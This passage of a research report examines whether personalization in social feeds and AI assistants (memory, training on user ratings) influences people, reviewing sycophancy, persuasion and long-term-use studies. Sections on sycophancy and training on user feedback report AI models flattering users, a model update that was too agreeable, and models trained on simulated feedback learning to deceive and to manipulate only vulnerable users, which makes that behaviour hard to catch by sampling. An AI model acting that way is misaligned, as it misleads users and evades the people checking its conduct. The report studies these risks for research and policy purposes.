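How people use a platform may matter more. Milli and colleagues describe "power users", a small group of active, technically skilled people who make considerable use of settings that most others never touch. In the X study, too, people on the chronological feed used the platform somewhat more often.

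If the people who switch are mainly experienced users with settled views, the unpersonalized option may protect people who were at little risk. But the algorithm shifted the opinions of X's chronological users when the researchers had them turn it on, so at least that group had something to gain from avoiding it.

### Why comparing switchers with stayers misleads

A company could easily publish a comparison of users who turned personalization off with users who left it on. Milli and colleagues tested whether such comparisons give the right answer by checking them against randomized experiments that Twitter had run on the same four features, with millions of users.

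In the timeline experiment, one group of users never got the ranked timeline, whatever their settings. The other group got it by default but could opt out. Comparing the two groups gives a reliable estimate of what ranking does. The researchers then ignored the first group, since an outsider without an experiment wouldn't have one, and compared people in the second group who had opted out with people who hadn't.

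The two methods gave opposite results. In the experiment, ranking increased the time people spent on their timelines. In the simple comparison, people with ranking spent less time on their timelines than those who had opted out.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this happens. Suppose a platform has 90 casual users for every 10 devoted ones. Casual users spend 20 minutes a day on the platform if their feed is ranked and 15 if it is chronological. Devoted users all opt out of ranking and spend 38 minutes a day on the chronological feed.

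| | Casual users (90) | Devoted users (10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that can't have ranking | 15 minutes | 38 minutes | 17.3 minutes |
| Group that gets ranking but can opt out | 20 minutes | 38 minutes | 21.8 minutes |

Comparing people within the second group, those with ranking spend 18 minutes less than those without it (20 − 38). But ranking actually adds 5 minutes for each casual user. The experiment recovers this number. The two groups' averages differ by 4.5 minutes, and 90% of the second group kept the ranked feed, so the effect on them is

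$$\frac{21.8 - 17.3}{0.9} = 5 \text{ minutes}$$

Researchers often try to fix such comparisons by matching people who are alike in other ways. Milli and colleagues adjusted for up to twelve characteristics, including account age, number of tweets and followers, and privacy settings. The estimates still had the wrong sign for the timeline, algorithmic emails and phone notifications. For the fourth feature, a filter for low-quality notifications, the sign was right but the estimates were between 2.5 and 5 times too large.

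Milli and colleagues offer two explanations for why people who opt out spend more time on Twitter, but the data can't show which is right. These people may be the few who really do prefer an unpersonalized feed and use the platform more because they now have one, in which case user control is working as intended. Or they may be power users who would have spent a lot of time there anyway.

The comparison is hard to fix because a person's tastes affect both which feed she picks and how much she enjoys the platform, and nobody records those tastes directly. Milli and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because one reason to give users control is that nobody understands their preferences well enough to choose for them, yet a sound comparison of their choices requires that understanding.

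Getting from 4.5 minutes to 5 in their experiment requires assuming that someone who used the ranked feed and then opted out behaves like someone who never had it. Milli and colleagues thought this reasonable for their four features, but gave an example where it would fail. A person who turns off friend suggestions after a year may already have built her network from them. The same problem arises on X, where people who turned the algorithm on followed new accounts that would still fill their chronological feeds. If a ranked feed changed people's political opinions and the change lasted after they opted out, a study that relied on this assumption could wrongly conclude that the feed had no influence.

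Meta's slow rollout in the Netherlands might allow a better comparison. If the company randomly picked the 4% who kept the old interface, they were like everyone else except that their choice of feed still didn't last. Comparing the two groups in full, including people who didn't switch, would show how much the new design changed uptake and time spent. It would be much less useful for measuring effects on political opinions, because probably only a small share of either group switched, and any effect on them would barely change the group average.

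### What low uptake does to the average

In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm on for seven weeks shifted people's opinions by about 0.12 standard deviations. Suppose the algorithm would shift every user's opinions by that much, and that switching to the chronological feed fully prevents the shift. If a share $u$ of users switch, the average shift across all users falls by $0.12 \times u$ standard deviations.

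| Uptake | Reduction in the average shift | Average shift that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0024 s.d. | 0.1176 s.d. |
| 24% | 0.029 s.d. | 0.091 s.d. |
| 80% | 0.096 s.d. | 0.024 s.d. |

The last row uses a hypothetical case in which the unpersonalized feed is the default. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, the reduction is about 0.05 points with 2% uptake and 0.6 points with 24%. A simple experiment would need about 1.3 million people in each of two groups for a margin of error of 0.0024 s.d.

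The table is only an illustration. The 95% interval for the 0.12 estimate runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so at 24% uptake the reduction could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 s.d. The table also assumes that switching fully prevents the shift, which may be true only for people who switch early. People who turned X's algorithm off after long use showed no measurable change in opinion. If most of the 2% or the 24% had already used a personalized feed for years, the true reduction could be close to zero.

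The effect may also differ between people who switch and people who don't. Gauthier and colleagues measured the 0.12 s.d. effect on people who had chosen the chronological feed, so it fits the 24% quite well. Nobody knows how far the algorithm had shifted the other 76%. If it had shifted them by 0.12 s.d. too, the option would have removed 24% of the total influence. If it had shifted them by 0.04, the option would have removed about half, and if by 0.24, about 14%.

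The calculation also leaves out indirect effects. People who switch still see posts that others wrote to do well in the ranked feed. If enough people switched, creators might have less reason to write such posts, and everyone's feed would change, but that seems unlikely at 2% uptake.

Turning personalization off can be worthwhile for the 2% who do it, even if the average barely changes. Among Facebook's Dutch users, 2% would be nearly 200,000 people. If the assumptions hold, each of them avoids the whole 0.12 s.d., however few others switch, so someone deciding whether to switch has little reason to consider uptake. A legislator who wants to protect the public needs to consider it, and would probably achieve more by changing the default than by making the menu easier to find.

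## Do AI assistants that learn about their users influence them more?

A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, but an AI assistant writes a new answer for the person who asks. It can adapt that answer to what she has told it before. The company can also adapt the assistant to all its users at once by training it on their ratings and behaviour.

Assistant memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. Typically, a language model summarizes the user's past conversations, and the assistant's software adds the summary to the text the model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model itself, but training does. During training, the model writes replies to a question, the company's software scores them using reward signals, and the process adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. These signals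 can include how often users click "thumbs up". Everyone then gets the adjusted model, including new users.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she refused to lend her brother money for a course and called the course a waste of time in front of their parents. He has stopped speaking to her, and she asks whether she was wrong. An assistant that knows nothing else about her might reply that she was entitled to refuse but should apologize for the remark.

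If the model's memory includes the note "feels her family takes her for granted, is learning to set boundaries", it might instead tell her that she set a healthy boundary, and leave out the apology. Someone else who asked the same question would still get the first answer.

Training could produce the second answer without any notes. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 70% of replies that take their side and 50% of replies that find fault with them. A model trained on those ratings will take users' sides more often. It may then tell her she was right, and tell her brother he was right to stop speaking to her.

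In the terms used earlier for feeds, memory adds tailoring, and training on ratings changes the goal.

### Memory and agreement

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them more than it should. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied whether information about a user makes a model more sycophantic. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for anything they would normally ask one, and the students averaged 90 queries each.

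The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers there had judged against the writer in all ten. The models answered each story with no information about the user, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile that summarized the history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

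| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

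A memory profile raised the share of cases in which Gemini sided with the user from under a third to roughly three quarters. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, hardly changed, so a company can apparently build a model that uses memory without becoming more agreeable.

The profiles contained only information from the histories, but for three of the models they had a much larger effect. One likely reason is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, so the comparison tests memory and that instruction together. Commercial assistants may use different instructions, which Jain and colleagues couldn't test because companies don't make their memory features available to outside software.

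Some of the effect also did not depend on the student's own history. When the researchers replaced that history with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. How well a model captured a student's personality made no detectable difference.

How well a model understood a student did matter for politics. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how closely Claude's and GPT 4.1 Mini's explanations of government policies matched their own views. Having a student's history made no difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude, and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini, when the model guessed very accurately than when it couldn't guess at all.

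Later tests suggest that sycophancy depends partly on how assistants build their memories. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that read the earlier chats directly, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from a conversation, possibly because the notes leave out the assistant's side of the discussion. Suppose a user wonders whether her medication causes her headaches, and the assistant explains why that's unlikely. If the note records only "believes her medication causes headaches", later answers will start from her belief rather than the correction.

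Some of an assistant's notes about a user should change its answers. A vegetarian should get vegetarian recipes, but her politics shouldn't affect what she is told about the unemployment rate. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy along these lines, as a failure in which stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that should be the same for everyone. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that most earlier tests put the user's opinion in her current message. She can then guess that it affected the reply, but she probably can't when the opinion comes from a note the assistant saved earlier.

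The problem could be more serious for personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user and update their own memories. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) argues that developers should treat this memory as a safety issue and test filters on what agents save, while checking how much useful personalization remains. For example, an agent might agree with a user that her landlord is overcharging her and save this as a fact, though nobody has checked the lease. Weeks later, it might draft a letter announcing that she will withhold rent, when she may have forgotten that the claim was unchecked and the agent's memory may not show it.

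Users can also push an assistant towards their views within one conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that models became more likely to abandon their position over ten rounds of objections. Ordinary personalization didn't significantly add to this, but objections in highly personal language did.

All these experiments measure what models write. An agreeable answer influences the user only if she believes it or acts on it, so showing an effect on people requires separate evidence.

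### Personal details and persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that personal details make AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received sociodemographic information about the participant. The topics varied in how strongly people held opinions on them.

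Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than participants who debated a human (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When GPT-4 and the human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This comparison combines the effect of the personal details with the effect of debating an AI instead of a human.

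Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details isolates their effect. The original article reported a significant difference, but the *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so they may have made no difference or more than doubled the odds.

The two estimates also imply that GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by about 22% compared with a human opponent (1.812 / 1.487 ≈ 1.22). In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the research, the advantage without personalization was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

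*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports a much larger test. In three studies with 76,977 British adults, the researchers told 19 models to persuade people about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

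The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. The simplest added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. Another trained the model on successful conversations, along with each participant's rating, explanation and nine other facts, such as age and political party. In the third, a separate model used the same information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

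On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 9.4-point shift from a typical conversation. No method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how much they shifted opinions. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

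The two experiments' results disagree less than they seem to, because their headline figures measure different things. Salvi and colleagues' 81.2% is the advantage of a personalized AI over a person, while the second experiment's 0.43 points is the advantage of a personalized AI over the same AI without information about the user. On the latter comparison, the second experiment, which had about 85 times as many participants, found a small effect, while Salvi and colleagues' experiment was too imprecise to detect or rule one out.

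Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models people's own reasons for their opinions, so a shortage of information doesn't explain the small effect. More likely, the models without this information soon got some of it from the conversations, which averaged seven turns. Someone who opposes a tax because she runs a small business will probably mention the business, and a model can then respond to that even if it hadn't been given the information beforehand. Good evidence may also persuade most people, which leaves less to gain from choosing a different argument for each person.

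Some kinds of personalization may be more persuasive than others. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes research in which personalization alone could do worse than a simple message, but became highly effective when the model used it to decide how to present statistics. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) tested 407 people on a fictional scenario they had no prior opinions about. Either fitting replies to the user's context or making the assistant warmer made it less persuasive, but doing both made it more persuasive. Neither change detectably affected how much people relied on the assistant.

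An assistant can also be very persuasive without personal information if the company has it promote products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of participants chose a sponsored product after talking to an assistant that promoted such products. When the researchers labeled these products and warned participants about them, 55.5% chose one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who chose after talking to the promoting assistant valued their products at least as much as those who had only seen the products placed in front of them. As with feeds, the assistant's goal may affect people's choices more than personalization does.

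### Training on what users reward

Training an assistant on users' ratings rewards it for saying whatever earns good ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get positive feedback.

In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. So training on all users' ratings can produce an assistant that treats people differently, and it may not need stored memories to do so if a conversation reveals enough about the user.

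Such behaviour is hard to catch by sampling. An inspector who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). Average ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, since manipulated users give good ones. However, the experiment shows only what this training can teach a model. Real users may reward manipulation less often than simulated ones, and companies normally combine user ratings with other reward signals.

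About six months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. On 27 April, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

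The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, and the company thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

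Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. The user trial was unlikely to show whether the model was sycophantic, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

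In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It also reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users' ratings are good.

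The update resembles what Williams and Carroll had warned about, though OpenAI describes a model that was too agreeable in general, not one that picked out vulnerable people. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company didn't report whether using the model for a few days had changed anyone's beliefs or decisions.

### Several weeks with an assistant

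In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment on the effects of an agreeable assistant. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o, or to use no AI. One version agreed with users, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. Participants who had an assistant used it 12 times over three weeks.

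People with the agreeable version became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than among people with the neutral version. People with the agreeable version were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers found no difference in how much time people spent with others or how willing they were to consider that they might be wrong.

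The assistant forgot everything after each conversation, so none of these effects required memory. The researchers controlled its behaviour through instructions, but a company could produce the same behaviour by training on ratings. The researchers also chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects in ordinary use may be smaller.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three versions and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable version. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering a less agreeable assistant may therefore have the same weakness as offering an unpersonalized feed, because many people will prefer not to use it.

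Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested memory more directly in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships every day for five days. One group's assistant received summaries of the earlier conversations, another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no prior information about its users.

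In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the assistant and to find it more useful, and personalization made no detectable difference to either. Nor did it make people accept more of the assistant's impossible suggestions in a final task. The group with memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (by 0.17 standard deviations), and the number of personal details they shared each day grew faster. If the second result holds up, memory encourages people to give the assistant more to remember. Both results come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of outcomes tested, so they could be due to chance.

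After the first conversation, however, people with either kind of personalized assistant were less inclined to follow its advice than people with an unpersonalized one (by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations). The assistant with memory had nothing to remember yet, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalize may have caused the difference. If so, this result has the same complication as the experiment on agreement.

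An earlier trial varied whether an AI could see previous chats. Memory had no effect on people's social and emotional health or on how much they enjoyed the AI, but it made them more likely to think of the AI as a friend rather than a tool.

In the longest of these experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both.

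| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People's preference for talking to AI grew when their conversations could become personal. It hardly changed among those who talked to AI daily about non-personal topics, so daily use alone doesn't explain the increase.

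These results have some limitations. At the start, 31.6% of one group and 20.2% of another said they would choose an AI, a gap that chance would rarely produce if the groups were about the same size. The researchers adjusted for people's initial answers, but the groups may have differed in other ways too. The analysis included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others had missed surveys or daily tasks. Participants also reported what they would choose, which may not match whom they later turned to.

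It also isn't clear that their preferences changed in the sense used in this report. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues found that people who spent five minutes telling an AI about an emotional experience rated it more supportive than they had expected. Afterwards, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of people who had talked to a human stranger. Someone who has always wanted a sympathetic listener and discovers that an AI can be one has changed her belief about AI, but she may want the same things from a listener as before.

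### Persuasion and lasting change

An assistant can change someone's attitude without changing her preferences. For example, a woman might support rent control because she wants housing to be affordable. If an assistant convinces her that the policy would lead to fewer new homes, she may oppose it for the same reason.

Attitude changes of this kind can last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after participants had talked to GPT-4o. Participants had a single conversation of around nine minutes, so the study doesn't show what repeated conversations would do.

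The experiment that came closest to measuring preferences found a much shorter-lived effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a study in which 200 Americans thought through a decision, some of them while talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those who talked to an AI gave more weight to personal concerns than a comparison group that couldn't interact with one. The shift occurred with all three systems, although nobody had instructed them to favour any values. The shift had receded by the next task.

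A temporary shift can have lasting consequences if someone makes an important decision during it, such as leaving a job, but it isn't evidence that assistants change what people want in the long run. One conversation may just bring some of a person's values to mind. Changing those values might take months of conversations that all lean the same way.

Hardly anything is known about that slower process. The trials with real users lasted between five days and four weeks, and mostly measured how people felt about the assistant or where they would go for advice. The four-week trial didn't test memory. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic tests of personalization and for studies that follow people over time in real settings.

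A better test would last at least six months and vary memory and training separately. Some people would have an assistant with memory and others one without, and half of each group would get a model trained on user ratings. At the start, at the end and three months later, everyone would make the same choices without the assistant's help, such as how to divide a free weekend between work, friends and time alone. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users easily has enough people for this test, but only the company that runs it can vary its memory and training.

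## Which findings about feeds apply to an assistant used without personalization?

Someone who doesn't want an assistant to learn about her can already prevent much of it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all let users turn memory off, and most also offer temporary conversations that they don't add to memory. Memory and training have separate settings, and none of these settings changes the model that writes the answers.

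| Setting | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Stored notes from new answers | Past chats, often the notes themselves, and the trained model |
| Temporary or incognito chat | The chat from later memory and training | Whatever she types, sometimes her written instructions, and the trained model |
| Deleting memories | The stored notes | The same facts in old chats, files or email, and the trained model |
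| Training opt-out | New conversations from future training | Memory, and a model already trained on other people's reactions |

Some private chat modes do less than their names suggest. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use everything the assistant has stored about the user. To prevent that, the user has to select "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude's incognito chats ignore memory but still apply any personal preferences the user has written. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. Meta says it can't access chats in its incognito mode, although TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports doubts about how well outsiders can check that.

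Deleting one fact can take several steps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to remove the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any file or connected app that contains the same information. ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers may also be incomplete, so users can't rely on it to confirm that a fact is gone. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation in Claude doesn't delete the notes that came from it. Copilot has another setting that links it to other products, and someone who turned off only memory could leave that link in place. In Microsoft's example, a chat about holidays changes what the user sees on Bing and on MSN, Microsoft's news site.

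Opting out of training has an exception for feedback. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user sends feedback on Gemini, Google may use the last 24 hours of her chats.

### Low uptake probably carries over

Few people left Twitter's ranked timeline when it was the default, and memory in assistants is increasingly on by default. Anthropic's memory feature was off by default when it was introduced in September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but it is now on by default for individual users, both free and paying. Gemini asks people whether to connect their email and other Google data, but it uses their past chats by default even if they tap "Not now", according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.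 Training is often on by default as well. Meta can use what people ask Muse, its personal agent, for training unless they turn that off (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

No company appears to have published the share of its users who turn memory off, so the nearest figures come from surveys and small studies. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people about using chatbots for emotional conversations. Of those shown a training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in such a conversation before. The odds of people being willing to use a chatbot were 60% lower with a memory switch than with a way to delete conversations, and 69% lower with a training opt-out. Some participants found the training opt-out hard to understand.

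In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a chatbot whose memory and training settings were behind the profile icon, as in ChatGPT. Nobody looked for the settings. When the researchers added a panel that displayed them, eight people explored them and five used at least one. Ten people are too few to estimate how many users would do the same, and a study about privacy may make people more careful than usual. But the result suggests that many users never think of these settings, rather than deciding against them.

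Dissatisfaction may also be more common than opting out. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 58% of respondents were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations, though DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and benefits from that result.

Low uptake is less discouraging for an assistant than for a feed, because people can use the unpersonalized option for the few conversations that matter most. A feed influences people through thousands of posts, so an hour a month on the chronological version would do very little. But someone who turns an assistant's memory off in only 2 of 100 conversations might choose the two in which she is deciding whether to leave her job. A count of users or conversations would not show how important those two were.

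### What remains after memory is off

X's algorithm can still influence a user's chronological "Following" feed through the list of accounts she follows. An assistant has no such list. If she deletes the assistant's notes about her and the material they came from, it loses its record of her, which gives her a cleaner start than the "Following" tab can.

The closest thing to a follow list is the instructions a user writes herself. After months of conversations about boundaries, the woman who quarrelled with her brother over a loan might tell Claude in her preferences to support her when she sets them. Claude would still receive that request in her incognito chats. ChatGPT wouldn't receive it in unpersonalized chats, because they don't use custom instructions or memory.

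She can also move what one assistant has stored about her to another company's assistant. Claude and Gemini both let users import this information (Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes how). This makes it easier to leave an assistant, but also easier to carry over its description of her.

Deleting an assistant's notes about a user doesn't change what the user has come to believe. More than a third of the persuasive effect of one conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. After four weeks of personal conversations with ChatGPT, more people said they would take personal problems to an AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether such changes fade faster once memory is off. Faster fading would be surprising, since both changes could occur without memory.

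Her new beliefs may also affect the memory-free conversation. If she has come to see the quarrel as her brother punishing her for setting a boundary, she will probably describe it that way, and so give the assistant much of what was in the deleted note.

The Facebook experiment found no measurable change in political attitudes after three months without the algorithm. Turning off an assistant's memory would probably produce a similar result, but for a different reason. Personalization added only about 0.4 points to the 9.4-point effect of a persuasive conversation, so removing it would leave nearly all of the effect. A null result would therefore not be evidence that the assistant has little influence.

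### What the user gives up

People spent less time on Facebook and on the Indian app without their personalized feeds. Someone who uses an assistant without personalization could lose more than a feed's user does, because the assistant's memory holds facts about her as well as guesses about her taste. It may record that her son can't eat nuts or that her report is due on Friday. Without that memory, she has to type those facts again or risk a useless answer.

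Companies also tie other functions to data settings. When Gemini's "Keep activity" setting is off, Google doesn't train on users' chats unless they send feedback, but they lose some connected apps and can't have Gemini carry out tasks in a remote browser. Incognito chats in the newest version of Claude can't create files or run code. Some of these losses look avoidable, since running a program doesn't require knowing whose it is. Like Instagram's missing messages, they make the unpersonalized option less attractive for reasons that have little to do with personalization.

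People may lose little by turning off personalization for ordinary conversation. In the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, people with a personalized assistant didn't find it detectably more useful than people without one. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a journalist preferred Gemini without personalization because the personalized answers had become distracting. But she is one person, and the trial covered conversations about relationships, not months of shared work. The loss is probably largest for long projects and for agents that act on a user's behalf.

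This suggests a middle course in which an assistant keeps the nut allergy and discards her politics. Feeds can't do this as easily because their profiles are mostly predictions. Claude already does some of this filtering. By default it saves projects and deadlines but not health, religion or politics, whereas Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalize answers. Filtering by topic wouldn't catch everything. A note that she "feels her family takes her for granted" might pass as everyday context, yet it could make the advice about her brother more flattering.

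### Nothing like newest-first

A chronological feed removes most of the personalization, along with the goal the ranking was optimized for. An assistant has no equivalent, because it has to write an answer, and its model was trained by rewarding some answers over others. An assistant without memory most resembles a popularity feed, which the company can still optimize for its users as a whole.

In the feed experiments, a feed's goal seemed to affect how hostile the average user felt more than tailoring did. Something similar seems to hold for assistants, whose persuasiveness depended more on the model's training than on personalization. Turning off memory wouldn't have protected anyone from OpenAI's overly agreeable update of April 2025, because the update changed the model itself.

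People who opt out of training still get a model that has learned from other users' reactions, and opting out may make that model worse for them. If 60 of 100 users reward agreeable replies, 40 reward candid ones, and half of the 40 opt out, the agreeable side's share of the training data rises from 60% to 75%. A feed that learns only from the users who stay has the same problem. The size of the effect can only be guessed, because nobody has published who opts out. The exception for feedback lets opted-out users object to flattery, but they hand over the conversation by doing so.

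### A second opinion

An assistant's unpersonalized option is better than a feed's in one respect, because a user can ask the same question with and without memory and compare the answers within a minute. Someone on X can't compare what she believes today with what she would believe if she had spent last year on the other tab.

According to Google, Gemini has offered a version of this comparison through a menu item, "Try without personalization", which rewrites a personalized answer. A new conversation is a better test, because Gemini can still use the earlier part of a chat after the woman turns personalization off. If the assistant with memory tells her that she set a healthy boundary, and the one without it tells her to apologize for her remark, the notes may be affecting the advice. She should ask each more than once, since a model can answer the same question differently by chance.

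Jain and colleagues' ten stories about conflicts allow a rough estimate of how often a memory-free reply would contradict a flattering personalized one. Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the writer in about 75% of replies when it had a memory profile and 30% when it had no information about the writer. If the two kinds of reply were independent, the memory-free reply would contradict the flattering one 70% of the time. If every story that drew a flattering reply without memory also drew one with it, both replies would be flattering in 30% of cases, so the memory-free reply would contradict 45 of every 75 flattering personalized ones, or 60%.

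For GPT 4.1 Mini, the corresponding figures are 89% and 73%, and the second opinion would help only 18 to 27% of the time. That model flattered people nearly as often when it knew nothing about them. Both are 2025 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the reason for the gap should still hold. A conversation without memory can reveal the effect of the notes but not a bias that the model has with everyone.

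She can look for that bias by opening another memory-free chat and telling the story as her brother would. If the assistant now says he was right to stop speaking to her, it is agreeing with whoever asks. Asking a friend or another company's model would also help, though that model may share the bias if both learn from users' ratings.

All of this depends on her wanting a second opinion. When people could choose between assistants, slightly more than half picked the agreeable one, often because it seemed to understand them. She may similarly dismiss the memory-free answer because it comes from an assistant that doesn't know her family.

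### Where the option protects less

Turning memory off doesn't stop an assistant from adapting to a user during a conversation. Williams and Carroll's models learned to pick out vulnerable users, and a chat without memory doesn't protect people from this if the signs of vulnerability are in what they type. On a popularity feed, by contrast, the company can't select different posts for vulnerable users, as long as it really ignores their behaviour.

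Memory can also protect people. A recovering gambler might tell an assistant about his addiction in March, then open a temporary chat in July to ask about betting systems. An assistant that remembered the March conversation could have a reason for caution that is missing in the temporary chat. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may still use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off, which covers emergencies but perhaps not a slow relapse.

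The word "unpersonalized" might mislead users. They could reasonably assume the answer is neutral and trust it more than one they knew was based on their history. No experiment seems to have tested this.

On current evidence, an unpersonalized assistant seems more useful than a chronological feed for checking a particular piece of advice, but less useful for protecting people from an influence that reaches all users through training.

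### Testing memory directly

People who turn memory off may already be more private, more skilled or more suspicious of AI than people who leave it on, so a company would have to assign memory at random to measure its effect.

A trial could enroll people who are opening their first account. For 24 weeks, a quarter would have memory on and a quarter would have it off. The rest would switch after week 12, half from on to off and half from off to on. Everyone would get the same model with the same instructions about tone, so that only memory differed. Many participants will have used other assistants, so the researchers should record that.

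Every four weeks, participants would answer the same questions about politics, their families and whom they would ask for advice. They would also make the same set of choices without the assistant's help, to reveal any change in preferences. A few practical tasks would measure how much less useful the assistant is to people without memory.

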